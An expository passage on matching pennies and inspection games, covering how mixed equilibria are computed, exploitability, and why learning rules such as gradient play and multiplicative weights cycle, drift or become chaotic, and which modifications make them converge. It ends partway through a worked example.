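# Matching pennies and inspection games: why learning agents cycle or randomise, and how predictable they are

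## The two games and how their mixed equilibria are found

Matching pennies is a two-player game in which each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and then both reveal their coins at the same time. One player (the matcher) wins if the coins match, and the other (the mismatcher) wins if they differ. The inspection game involves a similar conflict. One player chooses whether to break a rule, and an inspector, who pays for every check, chooses whether to check. The first player prefers to break the rule when the inspector doesn't check, and the inspector prefers to check only when there is a violation to find.

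Game theorists use both games as minimal models of encounters in which being predictable is a disadvantage. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, mentions shops that time their sales at random so that rivals and shoppers can't anticipate prices, and tax authorities that audit at random to deter evasion. People increasingly hand such decisions to AI agents. In these games, an agent that learns from experience can never safely settle on one action, and an opponent who also learns can detect any pattern left in its play. How well can an opponent predict such an agent, and what makes the agent harder to predict?

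### Matching pennies

Let the winner of a round gain 1 and the loser lose 1. Each cell below gives the matcher's payoff first.

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher plays heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Matcher plays tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In every cell of matching pennies, one player wants to switch. When both coins show heads, the mismatcher would rather play tails. If the mismatcher switches, the matcher loses and wants to play tails too. Once both coins show tails, the mismatcher wants to go back to heads, and after that switch the matcher wants heads as well, which returns both players to where they started.

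A *pure strategy* plays one action with certainty, and a *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Matching pennies therefore has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, as the walk round the table proves. It does have one in *mixed strategies*, in which each player draws an action at random from a probability distribution.

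To find the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. The matcher then earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above one half, the matcher does best to play heads every time. But the mismatcher's best response to that is to play tails every time, so q cannot be above one half in equilibrium. The same argument in reverse rules out any q below one half. So q must be 1/2, where heads and tails both earn the matcher zero, and by symmetry the matcher must also play heads half the time. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, reaches the same conclusion from the weaker assumption that each player wants the highest chance of winning the dollar.

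The method works because a mixed strategy can be a best response only if every action it uses is also a best response, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*. Otherwise, the player could earn more by moving probability from a worse action to a better one. A player who mixes in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between the actions in the mix. In these games the opponent's probabilities create that indifference, so we compute each player's mix from the other player's payoffs.

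Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one side wins, the other loses. Such a game has a *value*, the average payoff each side can guarantee itself. Here the value is zero for both sides, and each can guarantee it against any opponent by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

### Raising one prize

The dependence on the other player's payoffs has an odd consequence, which is easiest to see when one prize grows. Foster uses a version of the game that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt took to the laboratory in 2001. Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch, all prizes are positive, and a multiplier k sets Row's prize in one cell. With a base prize of $10 the table is:

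| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | $10k, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

At k = 2, this is ordinary matching pennies, with $20 for winning a round and $10 for losing it. At k = 8, Row gets $80 when the players choose Top and Left, and the other payoffs stay the same.

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 10p + 20(1 − p) dollars from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right. These are equal at p = 1/2, whatever the value of k. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns 10kq + 10(1 − q) from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when kq = 1. Raising Row's prize therefore changes only Column's mix. Column plays Left with probability 1/k, which is a half at k = 2, a quarter at k = 4 and an eighth at k = 8.

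Most people find this backwards at first, and experimental subjects do not play that way. If Column ignored the change and kept playing Left half the time, then with k = 8 Top would earn Row $45 on average and Bottom only $15. Row would play Top every time, and Column would respond by playing Right every time. Column therefore has to make the $80 cell rare enough that Top is no better for Row than Bottom. This happens when Column plays Left one eighth of the time, so that Top and Bottom both earn Row $18.75. The larger prize raises Row's average earnings only from $15 a round to $18.75.

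### The inspection game

Inspection games grew out of the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their later use in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Many of these models run over several periods. In an early game by Melvin Dresher, an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods, while the other side counts the visits and picks at most one period in which to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises Dresher's game.

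*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) defines the one-shot game with four numbers. A violator gains g, and loses p if inspected. An inspector pays k for an inspection and earns r for catching a violation. The penalty exceeds the gain (p > g), so a violator who is certain to be inspected loses by violating. The reward exceeds the cost (r > k), so an inspector gains by inspecting someone who is certain to violate. The table gives the violator's payoff first, with the amounts for g = 2, p = 8, k = 1 and r = 4 in brackets.

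| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Violate** | g − p, r − k (−6, 3) | g, 0 (2, 0) |
| **Comply** | 0, −k (0, −1) | 0, 0 (0, 0) |

The best responses again form a cycle. If the inspector is certain to inspect, the inspected party does better to comply. If that party is certain to comply, inspecting wastes money, so the inspector does better not to inspect. Without inspection the inspected party does better to violate, which makes inspecting worthwhile again.

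Let x be the probability of a violation. Inspecting earns x(r − k) − (1 − x)k, which simplifies to xr − k, and not inspecting earns zero, so the inspector is indifferent when x = k/r. Let y be the probability of an inspection. Violating earns g − yp and complying earns zero, so the potential violator is indifferent when y = g/p. The conditions p > g and r > k keep both fractions below one.

With the numbers above, x = 1/4 and y = 2/8 = 1/4, so violations and inspections each occur in 25% of rounds, independently of each other. On average, in every sixteen rounds the inspector catches one violation, misses three and makes three inspections that find no violation. The other nine rounds have neither a violation nor an inspection. Both sides have an average payoff of zero.

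The two fractions are also thresholds. At an inspection rate of 20%, a violation earns 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.4 on average, so the violator's best response is to violate every time. At 30% it earns −0.4, and the best response is never to violate. Ishikawa and Fontanari call k/r the deterrence threshold, because inspecting is unprofitable when violations are rarer than that. k/r contains neither g nor p, so a heavier penalty does not change the equilibrium violation rate.

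### Exploitability and the guessing rate

In a two-player zero-sum game, the standard measure of how much a player can lose by using the wrong mix is *exploitability*. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as the amount "a best-responding adversary wins beyond its game value". Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, defines the same quantity as the value of the game to a player minus the worst average payoff the player can get with their strategy. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

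If the matcher plays heads with probability 0.6, the mismatcher's best response is to play tails every time. This wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, for an average gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. Since the value of the game is zero, the matcher's exploitability is also 0.2 a round. If the matcher plays heads with probability p, exploitability is |2p − 1|, which is zero when p = 0.5 and 1 when the matcher always plays the same side.

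Exploiting an opponent is risky. The mismatcher who always answers with tails is playing a pure strategy, which has an exploitability of 1, and will lose every round if the matcher notices and switches to always playing tails. Staying at 50/50 avoids that risk but gives up the gain of 0.2.

In matching pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1, winning a round is the same thing as guessing the opponent's move and acting on the guess: the matcher copies the expected move and the mismatcher plays the opposite. If a player guesses correctly in a share a of rounds, the average gain is v = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, and therefore

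a = (1 + v)/2.

A gain of zero means correct guesses in 50% of rounds, the same as a coin toss. A gain of 0.2 means 60%, and a gain of 1 means 100%. This conversion helps compare results from very different studies, but it works only for these payoffs, not for Foster's dollar prizes or the inspection game. Luck also matters over short runs. In 100 rounds of pure guessing, the share of correct guesses has a standard deviation of five percentage points, so a gain of 0.1 over 100 rounds is weak evidence of doing better than chance. The gain also depends on the opponent, and a better one might have guessed correctly more often.

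The inspection game is not zero-sum, so its players' losses are better counted directly in payoffs. What matters there is the difference between the *inspection rate*, the probability of inspecting, and the *inspection draw*, the outcome on a particular occasion. A violator who knows only that the rate is 25% averages zero in the example above, whatever he does. One who learns each draw in advance violates in exactly the 75% of rounds without an inspection and averages 1.5, while the inspector pays for a quarter of the rounds and catches nobody. (The model charges the inspector nothing for a missed violation, which understates the harm of a leak in most real settings.)

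### Correct frequencies with a predictable order

A player can use each action exactly as often as the equilibrium requires and still be completely predictable. A player who alternates heads and tails shows heads in half of all rounds, but an opponent who notices the pattern wins every round. The guessing rate is then 100% and the player loses 1 a round, the same as a player who always shows heads.

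An opponent can exploit milder patterns in the same way, but gains less. Suppose a player switches sides with probability 0.6 after each round and repeats the last move with probability 0.4. In the long run heads and tails each come up half the time, so counting heads would not reveal the habit, as it would with the lopsided coin. But an opponent who always bets on a switch guesses right in 60% of rounds and gains 0.2 per round on average, the same as against the lopsided coin.

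In repeated play, equilibrium requires that after every possible history of past rounds, the next move is heads with probability one half, as far as the opponent can tell. An even split of heads and tails over all rounds is not enough. Foster separates two tasks for a player: to *select* a mixed strategy, which means choosing the probabilities, and to *implement* it, which means producing actions that follow them. The player with the 0.6 coin faithfully implements badly chosen probabilities, while the alternating player has the right probabilities but fails to implement them.

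### What a mixed strategy describes

In equilibrium a player earns the same from heads, tails or any mixture of the two, so it isn't obvious why anyone would mix in the right proportions. Game theorists have several answers, which differ on where the unpredictability lies.

The simplest interpretation of a mixed equilibrium is that players deliberately randomise, with a coin or some other device. Osborne and Rubinstein grant that poker players bluff at random and governments audit at random, but doubt that the equilibrium captures their motive for doing so. They point out that a tax authority wants taxpayers to know its audit strategy and is far from indifferent between different audit rates. Children playing a version of matching pennies with their fingers are mostly trying to guess or mislead each other.

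Another interpretation is that the probabilities are *frequencies in a population*. Half the people who might play the matcher always choose heads, half always choose tails, and one of them is drawn at random. Osborne treats this as equivalent to individual randomising, because a randomly drawn opponent plays heads with probability one half either way. The equivalence depends on the opponents being strangers, since anyone who meets the same person twice and remembers the first move can predict the second with certainty. Osborne and Rubinstein add that this interpretation needs an explanation of what keeps the population at those frequencies.

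The probabilities can also represent the opponent's uncertainty. Each player then picks a definite action, and the equilibrium is a pair of beliefs in which each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this interpretation predicts very little about behaviour, because every action is a best response to such beliefs.

John Harsanyi's *purification* theorem of 1973 explains how that uncertainty can arise. Suppose that in each round each player receives a tiny bonus for playing heads, known only to that player and spread evenly between −0.1 and +0.1. In equilibrium each plays heads when the bonus is positive and tails when it is negative. Neither player randomises, and each strictly prefers the move they make, yet an opponent who cannot see the bonus faces heads with probability one half. If the bonuses instead lie between 0 and 0.1,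 favouring heads, the matcher plays heads in about 51.3% of rounds and the mismatcher in about 48.8%, and both figures approach 50% as the bonuses shrink. Harsanyi proved that almost all games behave like this, provided the private differences are independent between players. If they are correlated, a player's own bonus gives information about the opponent's, and the construction can break down.

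Osborne and Rubinstein find purification fragile. For example, if a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can upset the equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a more serious difficulty for repeated play, based on a 2001 result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. Rational agents in matching pennies randomise only if they value both actions exactly equally, and a small random disturbance to the payoffs almost surely makes the values unequal. The agents then play deterministically, so either they fail to learn to predict each other or they don't act rationally on what they have learned. I think this is compatible with Harsanyi's result only because the timing differs. Harsanyi's private differences hide a move that the opponent has had no chance to learn, whereas a disturbance that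 stays fixed over many rounds does not hide the move.

In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson (2004) model players who each have a private estimate of the chance that the opponent will find out the player's mixed strategy before choosing. They conclude that an equilibrium mix generally represents both deliberate randomising by the player and the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player will use. When best responses form a cycle, as they do in both games here, at least some of the mix must be deliberate randomising.

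## Proofs that learning agents circle the equilibrium

The calculations so far assume that both players already use the right probabilities. A learning agent starts with other probabilities and adjusts them as it plays, while its opponent does the same. The simplest such agent is a *naive learner*, which improves its own payoff and treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. When two naive learners play matching pennies, their probabilities circle 50/50 instead of settling there. Mathematicians have proved this for a large family of learning rules.

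### Gradient play in matching pennies

Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability ½ + x and the mismatcher with probability ½ + y, so x and y are both zero in equilibrium. The matcher's average payoff is 4xy and the mismatcher's is −4xy. If the matcher plays heads 60% of the time and the mismatcher 70%, x is 0.1, y is 0.2 and the matcher gains an average of 0.08 a round.

A gradient learner changes its probability in whichever direction raises its own payoff, and moves faster when there is more to gain. The matcher's payoff rises by 4y for each unit of x, and the mismatcher's by −4x for each unit of y, so

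dx/dt = 4y and dy/dt = −4x.

The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(4y) + 2y(−4x), which is zero. The two strategies therefore stay at the same distance from the equilibrium and move round it in a circle for ever. A full turn takes π/2 units of time, about 1.57, whatever the size of the circle. (The radius can be at most ½, because a larger circle would need probabilities below zero or above one.)

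Suppose both players start by favouring heads. The matcher is winning and moves further towards heads, while the mismatcher moves towards tails. Once the mismatcher favours tails, the matcher is losing and moves towards tails too. When the matcher passes 50/50, the mismatcher turns back towards heads. The players are gradually following the same cycle around the payoff table that ruled out a pure equilibrium.

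Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, point out that these are the equations of a mass on a frictionless spring, which never comes to rest. The matcher's strategy corresponds to the position, the mismatcher's strategy to the momentum, and the distance from equilibrium to the energy.

A single agent that follows the gradient of a fixed payoff climbs until it reaches a peak. In a game, two agents climb different payoffs, and each agent's moves shift the other's peak. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, trace the difference to the matrix that describes how each player's gradient changes with both players' strategies. For a single agent this matrix is symmetric, which rules out cycles, but in a game it usually isn't. An agent can therefore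 lose by following its own gradient. In matching pennies, the matcher's payoff falls whenever x is further from zero than y, which is the case for half of each cycle.

### Finite steps

Real algorithms update in steps. With a step size of 0.05 and simultaneous updates, the new x is x + 0.2y and the new y is y − 0.2x. Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.04, so the distance grows by about 2% per step and doubles in about 35 steps. A full turn around the equilibrium takes about 32 steps. If the matcher starts at 60% heads and the mismatcher at 50%, the mismatcher reaches 100% heads after 86 steps.

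In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain this with a picture. In continuous time the players follow the circle, but a finite step goes along the tangent and ends outside the circle. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With a step size of 0.025, the distance from the equilibrium doubles in about 139 steps.

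The drift disappears if the players take turns, with the matcher updating first and the mismatcher responding to the matcher's new strategy. With the same step size of 0.05, x² + y² + 0.2xy stays constant. If the matcher starts at 60% heads and the mismatcher at 50%, their distance from equilibrium stays between 0.095 and 0.105 forever, on a slightly squashed circle. Bailey and colleagues prove that alternating gradient play cycles in this way in every two-player zero-sum game if the steps are small enough, which in this example means below 0.5.

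They also prove that an agent using the alternating rule has bounded *regret*, no matter how its opponent updates. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned in hindsight. Both results assume strategies can take any numerical value, whereas probabilities must stay between zero and one. This makes no difference for small circles around 50/50. Taking turns is common when people train neural networks against each other, but two independent players would need some way to keep to the order.

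### One family of learning rules

Gradient play belongs to a family of rules that learning theorists call *follow-the-regularised-leader*. Each player keeps a running score for every action, equal to what that action would have earned in total against the opponent's strategies so far. The leader is the action with the highest score. A player who always chose the leader would jump from one pure strategy to another, so the rule adds a penalty, the *regulariser*, that favours mixing. The player chooses the mixed strategy m that maximises

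s·m − h(m)/η,

where s is the list of scores, h is the regulariser and η is the learning rate. A higher learning rate weakens the penalty.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows how two choices of h produce familiar rules. Setting h to half the sum of the squared probabilities gives gradient play, with any probability that would leave the permitted range held at zero or one. Setting h to the sum of m log m over the actions (negative entropy) gives *multiplicative weights*, which multiplies each action's weight by e raised to η times the action's latest payoff, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

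For example, suppose the matcher is at 50/50 with a learning rate of 0.2 and the mismatcher plays heads 70% of the time. Heads earns the matcher 0.4 on average and tails −0.4. The weight on heads grows by a factor of e^0.08 and the weight on tails shrinks by the same factor, so the matcher now plays heads 54% of the time.

As its steps get smaller, multiplicative weights approaches *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of natural selection in which the share of each action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In matching pennies, if p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads, replicator dynamics keeps the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant. Players who start at 90% and 50% heads both swing between 10% and 90%. Their path also closes, though it looks more like a square with rounded corners than a circle.

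### The recurrence theorem

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the whole family behaves like this in continuous time. Their theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, in which both players use every action with positive probability. Each player's regulariser must be continuous, strictly convex, and smooth except where an action has zero probability, but the two players may use different regularisers. Under these conditions, almost every starting point is *recurrent*, meaning that play returns arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. "Almost every" means that a starting point picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

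The proof combines a conserved quantity with a preserved volume. The conserved quantity generalises x² + y² and is the sum of two terms, one for each player. Each term measures how far the player's current scores are from those that would produce the equilibrium mix. It changes at a rate equal to the payoff of the player's current strategy minus the payoff that the equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponent. The two rates sum to zero. The current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum, and the equilibrium payoffs cancel because each equilibrium strategy earns exactly the value of the game against any opponent. The gaps between a player's scores therefore cannot grow without limit.

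A small region of starting points in the space of score gaps can stretch and bend over time, but its volume stays the same. This is because the payoffs that update a player's scores depend on the opponent's mix, not the player's own.

Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that motion with these two properties is recurrent. Suppose we take snapshots of the blob at regular intervals. They all have the same volume and lie in a bounded region, so two of them must eventually overlap. If we run both back in time until the earlier one is the starting blob, they still overlap, so some of the points have returned to the starting blob.

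In matching pennies play repeats exactly, which is a stronger result than the theorem gives. The theorem is more useful in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the path may never close but keeps returning near where it started. Players can also learn well without settling down. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time every rule in the family has an average regret of at most a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the opponent does, which is about as good as regret can be.

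If a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that are not part of any equilibrium and keep cycling among the rest. They are certain to stop cycling only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure.

The theorem still holds if we multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number or add a constant to them. The inspection game still does not quite fit, but a short calculation gives the same result for gradient learners. Let x and y be how far the violation and inspection rates are above their equilibrium values, k/r and g/p. Violating earns py less than complying, and inspecting earns rx more than not inspecting. Therefore dx/dt = −py and dy/dt = rx, so rx² + py² stays constant.

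Suppose the reward is r = 4 and the penalty is p = 8, as before, and that violations start at 35% and inspections at their equilibrium rate of 25%. Violations then swing between 15% and 35%, and inspections between about 18% and 32%. Inspections rise while violations are above 25%, and violations fall while inspections are above 25%.

### Drift towards pure play

In continuous time the players stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium, but with steps of a fixed size the ordinary versions of these rules move away from it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, tracked the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the players' current strategies, a measure of distance that becomes infinite when a player drops an action that the equilibrium uses. They proved that with an interior equilibrium the divergence never falls, and that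 play moves towards the boundary, where at least one action has a probability close to zero. In matching pennies, a player who almost never uses one action almost always uses the other. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved convergence to the boundary for any constant step size. These results show that multiplicative weights does not inherit the stable cycles of replicator dynamics, although some researchers had expected it to.

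*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that under gradient play in games with two actions each, players who don't start exactly at the equilibrium eventually reach the boundary and stay there, so that at least one of them plays a pure strategy in every round. Their scores keep moving outwards by a roughly constant amount with each turn around the equilibrium, and the time a turn takes is proportional to how far out the scores are. Turns therefore get longer, so four times as many rounds produce only about twice as many turns, and an agent stays with each pure strategy for longer and longer.

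So far the agents have learned from each other's probabilities, which real players can't see. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021), each agent instead draws an action from its mix, and the other agent updates on what each of its own actions would have earned against that draw.

This makes the drift stronger. When agents learn from exact probabilities, two players who start at 50/50 stay there, because neither has a reason to change. When they learn from draws, one head from the mismatcher moves a matcher with a learning rate of 0.2 from 50% to 60% heads, and a second head moves it to 69%. Bailey and colleagues prove that the share of time spent in any region away from the boundary shrinks to zero, wherever play starts. In two-player games, both agents end up playing almost pure strategies almost all of the time, switching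 between them according to which has done better so far.

### Chaos

The learning rules are deterministic when agents see each other's probabilities, so in principle an observer could compute the whole future from the starting point. But Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that multiplicative weights with a constant step size is *Lyapunov chaotic* in the space of scores. This means that a tiny difference in the starting scores grows exponentially, so prediction fails in practice. In their example, an observer asks two agents playing matching pennies which side they prefer, and by how much. However precisely the observer knows where the agents started, the range of possible answers grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

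The proof uses volume again. In continuous time a blob of starting points keeps its volume, but each finite step enlarges it. In the gradient example with a step size of 0.05, every step increases the blob's area by 4%. A blob whose volume grows exponentially must also become exponentially wider, so points that began close together end up far apart. A small error takes at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds to double, where ε is the step size. Close to 50/50 in matching pennies, this is about 35 rounds for a learning rate of 0.2 and about 139 for 0.1.

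Cheung and Piliouras extend the result to other rules in the family, to agents that use different rules or step sizes, and to steps that shrink slowly. The kind of game matters more, because in coordination games, where both players gain by matching, multiplicative weights makes the volume shrink. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) extends the analysis to games that are neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative. The inspection game behaves like the competitive games. With the payoffs above and a gradient step of 0.05, the area grows by 8% a step.

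Chaos also depends on the details of the learning rule. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) contrasts multiplicative weights with its "optimistic" variant, a slightly modified rule that is stable in zero-sum games.

### Fictitious play and time averages

*Fictitious play* is the oldest of these rules. Each player counts the opponent's past moves and plays a best response to their frequencies, as if the opponent were drawing from a fixed mix. This is follow-the-leader without a regulariser. Cheung and Piliouras trace the study of learning in games to George Brown and Julia Robinson's papers on fictitious play, which showed that the players' average behaviour converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games.

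The rule is simple enough to work through by hand. If both players start with heads and repeat their last move when indifferent, the matcher plays as follows.

| Rounds | Matcher's move in every round | Matcher's share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Heads | 100% |
| 4–13 | Tails | 23% |
| 14–31 | Heads | 68% |
| 32–57 | Tails | 37% |
| 58–91 | Heads | 60% |

The share of heads approaches 50%, but the matcher plays a pure strategy in every round, and each run of the same move is about eight rounds longer than the last. Someone who bets that the matcher will repeat its last move is right in 53 of the 56 rounds from the second to the 57th. The mismatcher wins only 32 of the 57 rounds because it gives the first round as much weight as the latest one, and so reacts to each change far too late.

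Learning theorists distinguish a learner's *time average*, the average of all its strategies so far, from its *last iterate*, its current strategy. In many papers on zero-sum games, the claim that learning "converges to equilibrium" refers only to the time average.

A short calculation shows why the average converges for gradient play in continuous time. Since x changes at the rate 4y, the integral of y over any period is a quarter of the change in x. The matcher's probability stays between zero and one, so x can't change by more than 1. The average of y over T units of time is therefore within 1/(4T) of zero, and this bound shrinks to zero as T grows.

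A more general argument uses regret. Suppose both players have an average regret of at most 0.01 a round, meaning that no fixed action would have earned either of them over 0.01 a round more than they actually earned. Because the game is zero-sum, these two bounds together imply that no opponent can win more than 0.02 a round against either player's *average* strategy. In matching pennies, this puts both averages between 49% and 51% heads.

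The argument requires only low regret, so it applies both to players who circle the equilibrium at a constant distance and to players who spiral outwards. Bailey and Piliouras show in *Fast and Furious Learning* that the total regret of gradient play in matching pennies grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, even at a fixed step size. The average regret therefore goes to zero and the time averages converge to the exact equilibrium, while at least one player is playing a pure strategy.

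### What an observer can predict

A cycling agent plays heads about 50% of the time in the long run, the same as a fair coin, but an opponent who knows where the agent is in its cycle can predict its moves much better. If the agent moves round a circle of radius 0.3, its probability of heads swings between 20% and 80%. An opponent who always bets on the likelier side is right in 69% of rounds on average, for an average gain of 0.38 a round. The success rate is only 53% on a circle of radius 0.05 and 82% on the largest circle that fits. Outward drift therefore makes agents more predictable, as it takes them from small circles to near-pure play, where an opponent can guess almost every move correctly.

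An opponent who knows the learning rule, the learning rate and the starting scores can calculate the agent's current mix exactly, without observing it. The agent's scores record what each of its actions would have earned against the opponent's past moves, which the opponent already knows. The calculation works even when the agents draw their actions at random, because the agent's own draws never enter its scores.

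Chaos does little to protect a learning agent from being predicted. An opponent in matching pennies needs to forecast only the next move, and can correct the forecast after every round. Small errors matter much more in long forecasts. With errors that double every 35 rounds, a forecast 350 rounds ahead would need starting information about a thousand times more precise than a forecast of the current round. Separate theorems address how much an opponent can earn by predicting the agent's moves.

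### Limits of the proofs

All of these learners get more information than most real agents. Even the stochastic version assumes that an agent finds out what *every* action would have earned. This is reasonable in matching pennies, where the opponent's coin reveals it, but an inspector who stays at home may never learn whether there was a violation. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) surveys learning algorithms that set prices and place bids, and notes that they typically see only the payoff of the action they took. Algorithms for this kind of feedback are often similar to the gradient rules, which makes cycles plausible but doesn't prove that they occur.

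Chasnov and colleagues prove that gradient learners with noisy but unbiased estimates come close to an equilibrium with high probability, provided that the equilibrium is *stable*, meaning that exact gradient play would approach it. Their guarantee doesn't cover matching pennies, because exact gradient play neither approaches nor leaves that game's equilibrium.

Neural networks complicate this, because training changes their parameters and affects the probabilities only indirectly. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) studied a simplified version in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*. Each player adjusts a list of parameters, a smooth function turns them into a probability, and the probabilities go into a game such as matching pennies. In continuous time the players still cycle, and their probabilities, averaged over time, still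 converge to the equilibrium, as long as each player can reach its equilibrium probability from its starting parameters.

Without that condition, play can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. If the function peaks at 70% heads, an agent at the peak has no gradient to follow and may stay there. Flokas and colleagues construct games in which this happens from a region of starting points, both in continuous time and with finite steps. An agent that stops this way would not cycle, and an opponent could detect its bias by counting how often it plays heads. The functions in these proofs are also much simpler than a modern neural network, and the underlying game is a small table of payoffs.

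The proofs also assume that each agent follows a known update rule and never changes it. An observer of a real agent usually has to infer the rule from its moves, and the agent may be following a different one or none at all. Cheung and Piliouras, for example, do not claim that people use multiplicative weights or any similar rule. They argue that if experiments show people playing steadily near the equilibrium, people must be using some other method specifically suited to finding it.

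## Learning rules that settle on the mixed strategy

Naive learners in matching pennies circle 50/50 or drift away from it, and only their time averages converge. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that when payoffs vary periodically, for example with the seasons, even the time averages need not converge, although the equilibrium stays fixed. Several fairly small changes to the learning rule make the current strategy converge, not just its average.

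### Looking ahead

The *extragradient* method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, corrects the outward drift of plain gradient updates with a trial step. Both players make a plain update, compute their gradients at the new point, go back to their previous point, and take the real step using those gradients.

Suppose the step size is again 0.05, and the matcher plays heads 60% of the time and the mismatcher 50%. In the trial step the matcher stays at 60% and the mismatcher moves to 48%. At that point the matcher's gradient points slightly towards tails, so the real step takes the matcher to 59.6% and the mismatcher to 48%. In general, the new x is 0.96x + 0.2y and the new y is 0.96y − 0.2x, which multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.96² + 0.2² = 0.9616. The distance therefore shrinks by about 2% a step and halves in about 35 steps. Under the plain rule it grew by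 about 2% a step.

The *optimistic* gradient rule needs no trial step. Each player adds twice the latest gradient and subtracts the one before, in effect guessing that the gradient's next change will equal its last. In the same example, the distance soon shrinks by 2.1% a step.

Both methods bring the current strategies to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, provided that both players use the method, see each other's exact probabilities and take small enough steps. In matching pennies "small enough" means below 0.25 for extragradient and below about 0.14 for the optimistic rule. The proviso about both players matters. If only the matcher looks ahead, the matcher is in effect responding to a mismatcher who has already moved, which is the turn-taking rule that cycles for ever. (LOLA, an opponent-shaping algorithm, also stabilises play by anticipating the opponent's next update.)

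Looking ahead also works poorly when feedback is noisy. If the players see only each other's draws, a rough calculation that ignores the limits on probabilities at zero and one gives extragradient players a typical distance of 0.5 from equilibrium, which is the distance between 50/50 and pure heads. Smaller steps don't help, because they weaken the pull toward equilibrium as much as they reduce the noise.

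### A bonus for mixing

Another correction pays each player a bonus for mixing, equal to τ times the entropy of their own strategy. Entropy is zero for a pure strategy and highest at 50/50. Close to 50/50, the gradient equations become

dx/dt = 4y − 4τx and dy/dt = −4x − 4τy.

With the bonus, the squared distance from equilibrium falls at a rate of 8τ times its current value. Plain learners behave like a mass on a frictionless spring, and the bonus adds friction. In continuous time, giving the bonus to just one player is enough to stop the cycling in matching pennies.

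With finite steps, the bonus τ has to be large enough to outweigh the outward drift. At a step size of 0.05, τ = 0.2 shrinks the distance to the mixed strategy by 2% a step, the same as extragradient, but if τ is below about 0.1 the players still spiral outwards. Halving the step size roughly halves the bonus they need. Smaller steps also reduce the effect of noise. When players learn from random draws with τ = 0.2, the typical distance is about 0.5 at a step size of 0.05 and about 0.05 at 0.0005.

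In ordinary matching pennies the bonus doesn't move the resting point, because 50/50 is both the equilibrium and the strategy with the highest entropy. This is a coincidence of the payoffs. Suppose the matcher wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and the game stays zero-sum:

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher plays heads** | +3, −3 | −1, +1 |
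| **Matcher plays tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In equilibrium both players choose heads one third of the time, and the matcher wins 1/3 a round on average. If p and q are the matcher's and the mismatcher's probabilities of heads, players with the bonus come to rest where

log(p/(1 − p)) = (6q − 2)/τ and log(q/(1 − q)) = (2 − 6p)/τ.

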